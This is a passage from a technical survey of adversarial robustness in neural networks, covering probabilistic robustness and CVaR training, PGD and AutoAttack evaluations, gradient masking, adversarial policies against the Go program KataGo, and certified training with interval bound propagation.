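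Small tolerances are hard to check by sampling. *PRBench* uses 100 random perturbations per image, and at $\rho = 0.01$ an image with a true failure rate of 2% would still pass about 40% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that each image's failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion draws per image without a failure. *PROVEN* (2018) avoids sampling by adapting worst-case verifiers that enclose a network's outputs between linear functions of the input. If the noise is Gaussian, or consists of independent bounded values, a formula then gives an upper bound on the probability of an error. On MNIST and CIFAR, this certified much larger perturbations than the worst-case analysis did, even when only a small risk of failure was allowed, and with almost no extra computation.

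### Training between the average and the maximum

A developer who wants a network to tolerate only rare failures needs a training loss somewhere between the average over perturbations and the maximum. Take one image and 100 equally likely perturbations, of which 98 give a loss of 0.1, one gives 2 and one gives 8. The main candidates then have these values:

| Objective | Definition for one image | Value |
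| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | $\mathbb{E}[\ell]$ | 0.20 |
| $L^q$ norm, $q = 2$ | $(\mathbb{E}[\ell^q])^{1/q}$ | 0.83 |
| $L^q$ norm, $q = 10$ | the same | 5.05 |
| Value-at-risk, $\rho = 0.05$ | the smallest $u$ with $P[\ell > u] \le \rho$ | 0.10 |
| Conditional value-at-risk, $\rho = 0.05$ | the mean of the worst 5% of losses | 2.06 |
| Maximum | $\max \ell$ | 8.00 |

Rice and colleagues proposed the $L^q$ family of norms in 2021. The norm is the average at $q = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $q$ grows. Robey and colleagues object that the norm is hard to compute during training, and that no value of $q$ corresponds to a particular share of tolerated perturbations.

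Value-at-risk does match the tolerance exactly. At $\rho = 0.05$ it ignores both bad perturbations, since together they make up only 2% of the set. But it is difficult to minimise with gradients, so Robey and colleagues use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the tightest convex upper bound on it. CVaR has a convenient form,

$$\text{CVaR} = \min_\alpha \Big( \alpha + \tfrac{1}{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - \alpha,\, 0)\big] \Big).$$

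The training algorithm draws random perturbations of an image, moves $\alpha$ by gradient steps until about a fraction $\rho$ of the losses exceed it, and then changes the network's weights to reduce those losses. *PRBench* runs the method with 20 perturbations per image, so at $\rho = 0.05$ the tail above $\alpha$ is a single sample.

### What the tolerance buys

Robey and colleagues prove that, in one simple setting, tolerating rare failures can remove nearly all of the error added by requiring robustness. Each of the two classes is a Gaussian cloud in $d$ dimensions, and the perturbations fill a Euclidean ball of radius $\epsilon$. If a linear classifier must withstand every perturbation, its error exceeds the best achievable clean error by an amount that does not vanish as $d$ grows. With any fixed tolerance $\rho > 0$, the gap shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

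The geometry that produces this saving also weakens the standard. In 3,072 dimensions, a point needs to be only $0.042\epsilon$ from a flat boundary to stay on the same side under 99% of the perturbations, and $0.108\epsilon$ to do so under all but one in a billion. An adversary can move the point the full $\epsilon$ straight towards the boundary. A classifier could therefore meet a billion-to-one standard and still fail under a perturbation about a ninth of the permitted size.

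The experiments show the same pattern. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Robey and colleagues' CVaR training reached a clean accuracy of 93.82% and a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.55%, compared with a ProbAcc(0.01) of 82.90% for the best adversarially trained network and 79.17% for an ordinary network. But the CVaR network's accuracy under PGD was 0.71%, slightly below the ordinary network's. On MNIST, CVaR training and PGD training had almost identical ProbAcc(0.01) scores, 98.54% and 98.34%, but their accuracies under PGD were 26.03% and 94.45%.

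### Whether adversarial training does the job anyway

*PRBench* compares 13 training methods across 229 models, 7 datasets and 10 architectures. Its main finding is that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness as well, whereas training on random perturbations brings almost no adversarial robustness. These are some of its results for ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10. The attack is a 20-step Carlini-Wagner attack, and the last column is the clean accuracy multiplied by the column before it.

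| Training | Clean | Attack | ProbAcc(0.01), correctly classified images | ProbAcc(0.01), all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 47.39% | 98.24% | 84.8% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 49.18% | 98.01% | 82.2% |

AT-PR is a hybrid that runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it.

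The ranking of training methods depends on which images are counted. *PRBench* computes its probabilistic scores only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so a network is not penalized for losing ten points of clean accuracy. The stated reason is that giving the same wrong answer under perturbation is not meaningful robustness. That is a good reason to score a misclassified image as zero, as Robey and colleagues' formula does, but a poor one for leaving it out. When misclassified images are included, noise training ranks first and PGD training last.

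Adversarial training has a clearer advantage under heavier noise. When the uniform noise extends to 0.12, nearly four times the training radius, the PGD network correctly classifies 94.85% of noisy copies of the images it got right without noise, compared with 70.48% for the noise-trained network and 47.07% for the ordinary one. Multiplying these figures by each network's clean accuracy gives 79.5%, 66.4% and 44.6%, so the order is unchanged. The claim that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training therefore holds for noise well beyond the training radius, but at the radius itself the loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain.

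*PRBench* also weakens the practical case for CVaR. In its tests, CVaR took 61 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 30 for PGD training and 3 for simple noise training, although Robey and colleagues describe their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also four points below the figure they reported. However, methods based on random noise generalise better. At 8/255, probabilistic robustness fell from training to test images by 3.9 points for CVaR, 4.8 for noise training and 11.4 for PGD training.

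*PRBench* cautiously suggests that separate methods for probabilistic robustness may not be needed much in practice. But the last column of the table supports one such method, noise training, for a user who faces only mild noise, because it takes little compute and keeps nearly all of the clean accuracy.

### Training on samples that resemble attacks

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhao is a co-author of this paper and of *PRBench*) tries to improve on both approaches by replacing the single worst perturbation with a random sample of bad ones. For each training image, the algorithm starts from a random image and takes 100 steps. Every step adds a little noise and moves the image towards a higher loss and a smaller distance from the original. The results are approximately samples from a density proportional to

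$$\exp\big(c_2\,\ell(x') - c_1 \|x' - x\|_2^2\big),$$

which favours images that are both close to the original and hard to classify. The network then trains on these samples with weights proportional to $\exp(-\beta \ell)$, so that the most extreme ones count for less.

The method's theoretical support is a lower bound on probabilistic robustness. The paper writes it using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, but the terms cancel to leave

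$$PR(x) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[\ell(x+\delta)]}{\ell_{\min}},$$

where $\delta$ is Gaussian noise and $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss at any misclassified point. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, $\ell_{\min}$ is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the network gives the true class a probability of at most one half wherever it makes an error. An average loss of 0.0069 under noise therefore guarantees a probabilistic robustness of 99%.

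This bound improves as the average loss under ordinary Gaussian noise falls, so it gives no particular reason to train on samples that resemble attacks. The paper proves that with full weights and many samples per image, the procedure converges to training on plain noise. In practice, the paper uses one sample per image and $\beta = 0.001$, so two samples whose losses differ by 10 differ in weight by only 1%. This makes the procedure very close to unweighted adversarial training with an unusual attack.

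The method raises probabilistic robustness but considerably lowers accuracy under attack. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and noise at scale 0.2, probabilistic robustness rose from 77.03% with PGD training to 80.62%, while accuracy under a PGD attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. At noise scale 0.1, the gain was only 0.27 points. On CIFAR-100, a larger network gained more, going from 58.99% to 67.12% at scale 0.2, and lost about seven points of accuracy under attack.

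The benefit of the weighting is less clear. Removing it lowered the score of that larger network from 67.12% to 63.98%, but made almost no difference to ResNet-18 on the same data (59.78% with the weights and 59.83% without). The tables don't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs, and since the weights are nearly equal, the three-point difference could easily be chance.

### An adversary searches

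Suppose a random perturbation of an image has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the model fail. Random sampling would take a billion attempts on average to find a failure, but an attacker who follows the gradient may need only a few dozen steps if the loss rises towards the failure region. The attacker can then reuse that perturbation to make the model fail on the image every time.

*PRBench* reports results for a large vision transformer (another type of image network) trained on uniform noise. Its clean accuracy was 98.04%, and 97.93% of the images it classified correctly met the 99% standard. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 0.0%.

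Even without an attacker, published tolerances of 1% to 10% are far too loose for many safety-critical uses. If a camera system classifies 30 frames per second, with fresh noise in every frame, and fails at exactly the tolerated rate, it makes an error about every three seconds at $\rho = 0.01$. At a rate of one in a billion, it makes about one error a year. That might be acceptable for a single machine, but not for a fleet of 100,000 if each error could kill someone.

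The probabilistic standard is sufficient when engineers know the distribution of disturbances, nobody gains by causing a failure, and the tolerated failure rate is low enough given the number of inputs and the harm from one error. A factory camera that sorts parts under sensor noise could meet all three conditions. A malware filter or a face-recognition gate does not, because people have a reason to search for inputs that get through. Where a single failure would be irreversible, the standard is sufficient only if the tolerated probability of failure over the system's whole lifetime is small enough and someone can verify that the system meets it.

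### Choosing the distribution to resemble an attacker

Defenders of the probabilistic view can reply that they don't have to use uniform noise. Rossolini's noise, for example, is biased towards the direction of a known attack. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* seeks a conservative estimate of the risk when the distribution is unknown.

This reply helps against attackers whose habits are predictable. But if the distribution is fixed in advance, an attacker can choose perturbations to which it gives almost no probability. And if the defender guards against every distribution on the perturbation set, the worst one puts all its probability on a single failure:

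$$\inf_r P_{\delta \sim r}[m(x+\delta) > 0] = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the network is right everywhere in the set,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Averaged over test images, this is robust accuracy again.

CVaR lies between these two extremes. At tail share $\rho$, it equals the highest average loss that an attacker can cause with a distribution whose density is nowhere more than $1/\rho$ times that of the original noise. Training with $\rho = 0.01$ therefore prepares a network for an attacker who can make any perturbation up to 100 times as likely as it is under that noise. A gradient search that finds a one-in-a-billion region every time makes that region a billion times as likely.

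## The case for testing with strong attacks

An attacker who follows gradients can find failures that random noise would almost never hit, but a developer can run the same search before release. On this view, nobody needs to know the exact worst case if the strongest available attacks, given plenty of computing time, fail to find an error.

An attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so accuracy under attack can overstate robust accuracy but never understate it. Whether strong attacks are good enough in practice depends on how much they overstate it.

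### Projected gradient descent

PGD treats an attack as a maximisation problem. The quantity to maximise is usually the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, run it as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
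2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value, and move each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has left its permitted range, put it back at the nearest end of the range. Then return to step 2.

As a formula, with $\Pi$ for the correction in step 3,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big( x^t + \alpha\, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x^t), y)\big) \Big).$$

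With a radius of 8 and a step of 2, a colour value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient is positive for two steps, it moves to 107 and then to 109, which the correction reduces to 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 106. All 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move this way at once. Using only the sign of the gradient makes sense because the $\ell_\infty$ distance counts only the largest change, so moving every value by the full step uses no more of the allowed distance than moving one.

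The loss has many local maxima, and PGD can stop at one that isn't the highest. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images. The maxima it found were far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The group conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. They compared robustness to such attacks with security in cryptography, where a system only has to resist adversaries with limited computing power.

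The experiment is good evidence that no better maximum is easy to reach. If 100,000 random starts all miss a maximum, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starting points lead to it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima could still exist. Ordinary evaluations use far fewer starts. If ten random starts all miss a maximum, the same confidence level only shows that fewer than about 26% of starting points lead to it.

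### Training on the attack's results

Adversarial training uses the same attack to choose the network's weights. It tries to solve a min-max problem by finding the weights that minimise the average, over images, of the maximum loss in each perturbation set. At each training step, PGD perturbs every image in a small batch, and the developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this adjustment if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum, because the gradient at that maximum then gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

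Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At 8/255, its attack accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM (a single gradient step), 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. On MNIST, where each pixel could change by up to 0.3, attack accuracy fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts. So even for a well-trained network, attack accuracy depends on the strength of the attack.

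The training goal is also flawed in practice, because PGD finds only a lower bound on the inner maximum. Training reduces that bound, and a network can achieve this by making high-loss perturbations harder for PGD to find. Mądry and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained networks on FGSM perturbations at large radii. The networks learned to handle that narrow set of perturbations but had no robustness to PGD.

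### Defences that only stopped the search

A defence can also make PGD fail without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose a network rounds each colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker can avoid this by keeping the rounding when running the network but ignoring it when calculating gradients. An attack designed for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

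Many published image defences failed when researchers tested them with strong attacks. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. The following year, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though their inventors had already tried adaptive attacks.

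Much of this evidence comes from careless testing, so it does not show that careful testing fails. The 2020 result is harder to dismiss because people who knew about the problem and tried to avoid it still overestimated their defences. They also had a conflict of interest, since a stronger attack would have made their own work look worse.

### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) presents AutoAttack, a test meant to give results that do not depend on how well somebody tuned it. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correct only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four.

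- **APGD on cross-entropy** is PGD with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of $2\epsilon$, halves them when progress slows, and resumes from the best point so far.
- **APGD on a different loss** aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
- **Square Attack** is a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

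The second attack is needed because cross-entropy can mislead the search. Suppose the logits are 4.1 for cat and 3.3 for dog, and someone multiplies every logit by 200. The network makes the same predictions as before, but the probability of dog falls to about $10^{-70}$, which a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient vanishes with it. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

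$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the true class's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the margin, and the division cancels any rescaling.

Even when the gradients are fine, maximising cross-entropy can also lead an attack to select a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two perturbed versions of one image. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30.25% and its closest rival 20.24%, so the network still classifies the image correctly, with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the true class has 34.74% but a single rival has 57.45%, so the network is wrong. The loss is lower, at 1.057, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would select the first version.

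Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. They measured a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in 8. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, tested at a radius of 8/255 or very close to it. They are Mądry and colleagues' network and the defences by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Xiao and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020).

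| Network | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

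Used alone, any of the first three attacks could have given a very inaccurate estimate of some network's robustness. Xiao and colleagues' defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the output jump as the input changes. Random search broke this defence much more often than the gradient attacks did. Adversarial training held up far better, losing three points of accuracy.

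### RobustBench and the 2026 record

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank networks on its public leaderboard. Its maintainers argue that a standard test can usually estimate robustness accurately if the benchmark restricts the kinds of model it accepts. They also invite adaptive attacks, especially on models where AutoAttack shows signs of overestimating robustness, because they want to list the best known estimate for each model.

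*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255 in July 2026, when it contained 98 robust models. Their average accuracy under attack was 53.44%. The highest was 75.28%, a record set in 2024 by a model with a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

Two papers produced this result. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a very large network on 300 million synthetic images and reached 73.71% accuracy under attack. They estimate that training with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation per iteration. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, then modified the finished network. Before each activation function, their method replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average. This raised accuracy under attack by 1.57 points with almost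 no loss of clean accuracy.

Those last 1.57 points deserve less confidence than the rest. Amini and colleagues say that the replacement masks gradients, much as rounding does. Their adaptive attack on a small ResNet-18 left 53.56% accuracy, but ordinary APGD left only 50.37% on the same network, so the adaptive attack was weaker than a standard one. The adaptive attack also took gradients through the masking step instead of ignoring it. In the method's favour, Square Attack, which masking cannot affect, left 60.30%, up from 57.37% before the modification. Against Xiao and colleagues' defence, by contrast, Square Attack was the most successful of the four attacks.

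A perfect score may be the wrong target for this benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues predict from scaling laws that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however much compute developers use. In a small study with human volunteers, they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the attacked images. The benchmark counts a network as wrong when it correctly recognizes such a change.

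### How far newer attacks have moved the figures

If AutoAttack were missing many adversarial examples on well-trained networks, then longer searches and new attacks should keep lowering the numbers. Mostly they haven't.

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) added another attack with many target classes to AutoAttack, and accuracy fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 points. PGD with 50 steps and 1,000 starting points left accuracy higher than AutoAttack did. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), the extended version of AutoAttack raised the attack's success by 0.08% and took more than five times as much computation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested BETA, an attack based on a different formulation of the problem, on the top RobustBench models and found that it performed the same as AutoAttack. Bartoldson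 and colleagues note that even under 40-step PGD, which takes fairly little computation, accuracy tends to be only about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) compared several defences that act while the network is in use. A stronger version of AutoAttack made only a marginal difference to all of them except SODEF, which lost about 9 points. An attack that doesn't use gradients had also beaten standard AutoAttack on SODEF, which is a sign of gradient masking. A developer can often tell from such signs that AutoAttack's figure is unreliable.

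Several attacks can agree and still overestimate a network's robustness, because most of them follow gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples. Croce and Hein's tests of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network show this happening slightly. Both versions of APGD left 90.57% accuracy, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, left 88.56%. This doesn't contradict the conjecture about PGD, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but a real adversary can use other kinds.

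A proof gives a better check where one is available. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests had an attack accuracy of 93.96% and a certified accuracy of 93.32%, so the attacks overstated its robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. But its developers had trained it to be easy to verify, and attacks may be unusually reliable on such networks. For the networks at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the main reason to trust the measured accuracies is that many people have attacked the networks and the numbers have barely changed. That is decent evidence for an average over 10,000 images, but much weaker evidence that any particular image is safe.

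The sample of images is another source of error. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) attacked ImageNet models on a new set of a million images and found that the results differed significantly from those on the usual, much smaller test set.

### A digit that survived PGD

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of PGD missing a successful attack. They took a handwritten eight from MNIST and let each pixel change by up to 0.1. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and a small convolutional network still classified the worst image PGD found as an eight. An exhaustive search then found a permitted perturbation that made the network classify the image as a two.

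Exhaustive search checks patterns of neuron activity rather than every possible image. In a network with ReLU activations, each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a solver fixes which neurons do which, the network is linear and the worst perturbation is easy to calculate. The solver works through these patterns and discards large groups at once when it can show that they contain no error. In the worst case it has to go through them all, which is why the method works for small networks but not for the large ones on the leaderboard.

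One digit is too few to tell how often this happens, and AutoAttack, which came later, might have found the error. But extra steps are no substitute for a proof. All ten runs ended at local maxima where the network was still right, and more steps of the same size add little once a run has reached a local maximum.

### Superhuman Go programs

Researchers have tested the same idea outside images, in the board game Go. The open-source program KataGo plays far better than any human, so its average performance is excellent. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program purely to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that this adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

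The adversary beat KataGo with a trick rather than by playing Go well. It led KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then captured the group, which KataGo had failed to protect. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. Tom Tseng and colleagues, again with FAR AI, tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the second defence, they repeated adversarial training in rounds, alternating between training a new adversary and training KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. They then trained fresh adversaries, which won 91% of games against the first defence, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the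 reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring.

So a program could do well against every attack in its training and still lose most of its games to the next one. Adversarial training has a much better record on CIFAR-10, probably in part because attacks on images are easier to search for. An image attacker can calculate a gradient through the whole network and test a perturbation in a fraction of a second. A Go attacker has to find a strategy that works over hundreds of moves, so each round of testing covers a far smaller share of what an opponent could do. Language models are closer to Go in this respect, and defences for them that pass a fixed set of tests have often failed against adaptive attacks.

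## The case for proof by interval bound propagation

A defence that has survived every attack so far can still fail against a new one, as the Go programs did. Supporters of formal verification conclude that only a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss can show that a defence is robust, because the bound also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

In 2018, two groups computed such bounds during training, so that the network would learn to keep the bound low. In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) borrowed abstract interpretation from program analysis, where it follows whole sets of values through a program instead of one value at a time. They offered several ways to represent the sets, which trade speed against precision. Gowal and colleagues argued for the crudest one, a lower and an upper limit for each neuron.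 Earlier work had suggested that good certified accuracy needs tighter bounds that take more computation. They replied that interval bounds are loose on most networks, but training can find weights for which the bounds are nearly exact.

### Pushing a box through the network

The perturbation set is a box, with one interval for each colour value. IBP describes each interval by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, which is half its width.

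Fully connected and convolutional layers are affine, which means that each neuron adds up its inputs with fixed weights and then adds a constant. If the layer computes $Wz + b$, the new centres and radii are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. Take a neuron that computes $2z_1 - 3z_2 + 1$, with $z_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $z_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The centre is $2(0.5) - 3(0.2) + 1 = 1.4$ and the radius is $2(0.1) + 3(0.1) = 0.5$, so the output lies between 0.9 and 1.9. The minus sign disappears from the radius because an adversary who wants a high output can raise $z_1$ and lower $z_2$ at the same time. For this one neuron the interval is exact.

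The ReLU activation never decreases as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of the interval. An input between −2 and 3 becomes an output between 0 and 3. The same rule works for the sigmoid, tanh and any other increasing function.

Repeating these two steps for every layer takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training data with a small network. It took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD, and two minutes with a tighter certified method by Eric Wong and colleagues.

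### From the last layer to the margin

At the end, every logit has an interval. The worst-case logits combine the lower limit for the true class with the upper limit for every other class. If the true class still has the highest logit, the image is certified.

This combination can be more pessimistic than necessary, because the logits depend on the same inputs. Suppose the last hidden neuron $h$ lies between 0 and 2, and the cat logit is $3h + 1$ and the dog logit is $2h$. The cat logit then lies between 1 and 7 and the dog logit between 0 and 4, so the worst-case margin appears to be $1 - 4 = -3$. But the margin is $(3h+1) - 2h = h + 1$, which is never below 1.

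Gowal and colleagues avoid this error by folding the last affine layer into the property they want to prove. They subtract the two classes' weights before bounding anything. If $w_y$ and $w_c$ are the last-layer weights of the true class and a rival class $c$, the lower bound on the true class's lead over $c$ is

$$\underline{m}_c = (w_y - w_c)\cdot\mu + b_y - b_c - |w_y - w_c|\cdot r ,$$

and the lowest of these over all rivals is the certified margin $\underline{m}(x)$. The cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between logits, so the interval loss becomes

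$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}} = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{c \neq y} e^{-\underline{m}_c}\Big).$$

It is still pessimistic, because different rivals may reach their best scores at different perturbations and the formula grants all of them at once.

Folding the last layer helps small networks most. On MNIST with a radius of 0.4, Gowal and colleagues trained each variant ten times and compared the median share of test images that the intervals failed to certify. Folding lowered this median from 25.67% to 24.94% for the small network, but only from 16.39% to 16.33% for the large one.

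### A network worked by hand

Most of the looseness comes from the hidden layers. A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show it:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad s = h_1 + h_2 .$$

Let $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$. For each $x$, one hidden neuron is zero and the other equals $|x|$, so $s = |x|$, which ranges over $[0, 1]$.

IBP gives a wider range. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, so after the ReLU both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie in $[0, 1]$. Adding these intervals gives $[0, 2]$, which is twice as wide as the true range. The output could reach 2 only if both neurons equaled 1, but $h_1 = 1$ requires $x = 1$ and $h_2 = 1$ requires $x = -1$. The bound is loose because IBP bounds each neuron separately and ignores their dependence on the same input.

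If the true class has a logit of 1.5 and its only rival has logit $s$, the actual margin never falls below 0.5, so the network is robust. But IBP's lower bound on the margin is −0.5, so IBP cannot certify the network's robustness.

The same thing happens without any ReLU. *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a layer that rotates a square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the tilted square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the original. A second such layer returns the real square to its original outline, but IBP rotates the enlarged box instead and ends up with a box twice as wide as the original. After ten layers, the box is 32 times as wide as the real square. This is called the wrapping effect, and it can make the final bound useless in a deep network even when the error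 in each layer is small.

### Splitting the box

The error in the hand-worked network disappears if the input interval is split at zero. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, $h_1$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and $h_2$ is 0, so $s$ lies in $[0, 1]$. On the other half, the bounds on $h_1$ and $h_2$ are swapped, so $s$ again lies in $[0, 1]$. The two halves together cover every input, and each has a certified margin of 0.5.

Branch and bound turns this trick into a general method:

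1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole box. If it is positive, the box is safe.
2. Otherwise, run the network at a promising point in the box, such as one that an attack found. If the network is wrong there, the image is not robust and the search ends.
3. If neither happens, split the box and treat each part in the same way.

Splitting the range of every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image in half would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes, so verifiers for image networks usually split on neurons instead, as did the exhaustive search that found the misread eight. Each split creates one branch where a particular ReLU's input is positive and another where it is negative. Splitting continues until the network is linear within each remaining branch, which makes the branch easy to solve. Branch and bound can therefore turn an incomplete verifier, which may fail to prove a true property, into a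 complete one, as Kaulen and colleagues describe.

A complete verifier is only guaranteed to reach an answer eventually. Kaulen and colleagues note that verifying even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by running the network once, but proving that none exists can take exponentially long with every known method. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of branches. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual share of undecided neurons at about 1%. Gowal and colleagues' large network has 230,000 hidden neurons, so at that rate 2,300 would be undecided, giving up to $2^{2300}$ branches. A good bound makes the search feasible by closing most branches early.

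### Training on the bound

IBP is simple enough to differentiate, so a developer can train on the interval loss just as on any other loss. Gowal and colleagues combine it with the ordinary loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\, \ell(f(x), y) + (1-\kappa)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{interval}}(\epsilon).$$

Suppose an image of a cat gets a logit of 4.1 for cat and 3.3 for dog, with no other classes. The ordinary loss is 0.37. If the certified margin is −1.2, the interval loss is 1.46, and weighting the two losses equally ($\kappa = 1/2$) gives a total of 0.92. Training can reduce the interval loss by making the network more confident in the right class or by making the intervals narrower. A low enough interval loss proves that the network is robust on that image.

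Training fails if it starts with this loss at the full radius. With common random starting weights, a fully connected layer with 512 inputs multiplies the radius by about 26, and a ReLU halves an interval centred on zero. Three such layers turn a radius of 8/255 into about 65, while the logits are around 1, so the interval loss is enormous for every image. A network that gives all ten classes the same logit, whatever the input, has perfectly tight bounds and a loss of only $\ln 10 = 2.30$. Training can therefore easily reduce the loss by shrinking the weights until the output no longer depends on the image.

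When Gowal and colleagues left out the gradual increase in $\epsilon$, none of their MNIST models trained successfully. The best accuracy was 11.35%, exactly what a classifier would get by labeling every test digit "one", so that model was probably giving the same answer for every image.

Their remedy is to start at $\epsilon = 0$, where the interval loss equals the ordinary loss, and raise $\epsilon$ slowly. The network first learns to classify, then adjusts to bounds that loosen gradually. For CIFAR-10, they trained for 5,000 steps on the ordinary loss, raised $\epsilon$ over the next 50,000 and continued for another 45,000. They also found that training at a larger radius than the test radius can help. Their best MNIST network at a test radius of 0.3 was trained at 0.4.

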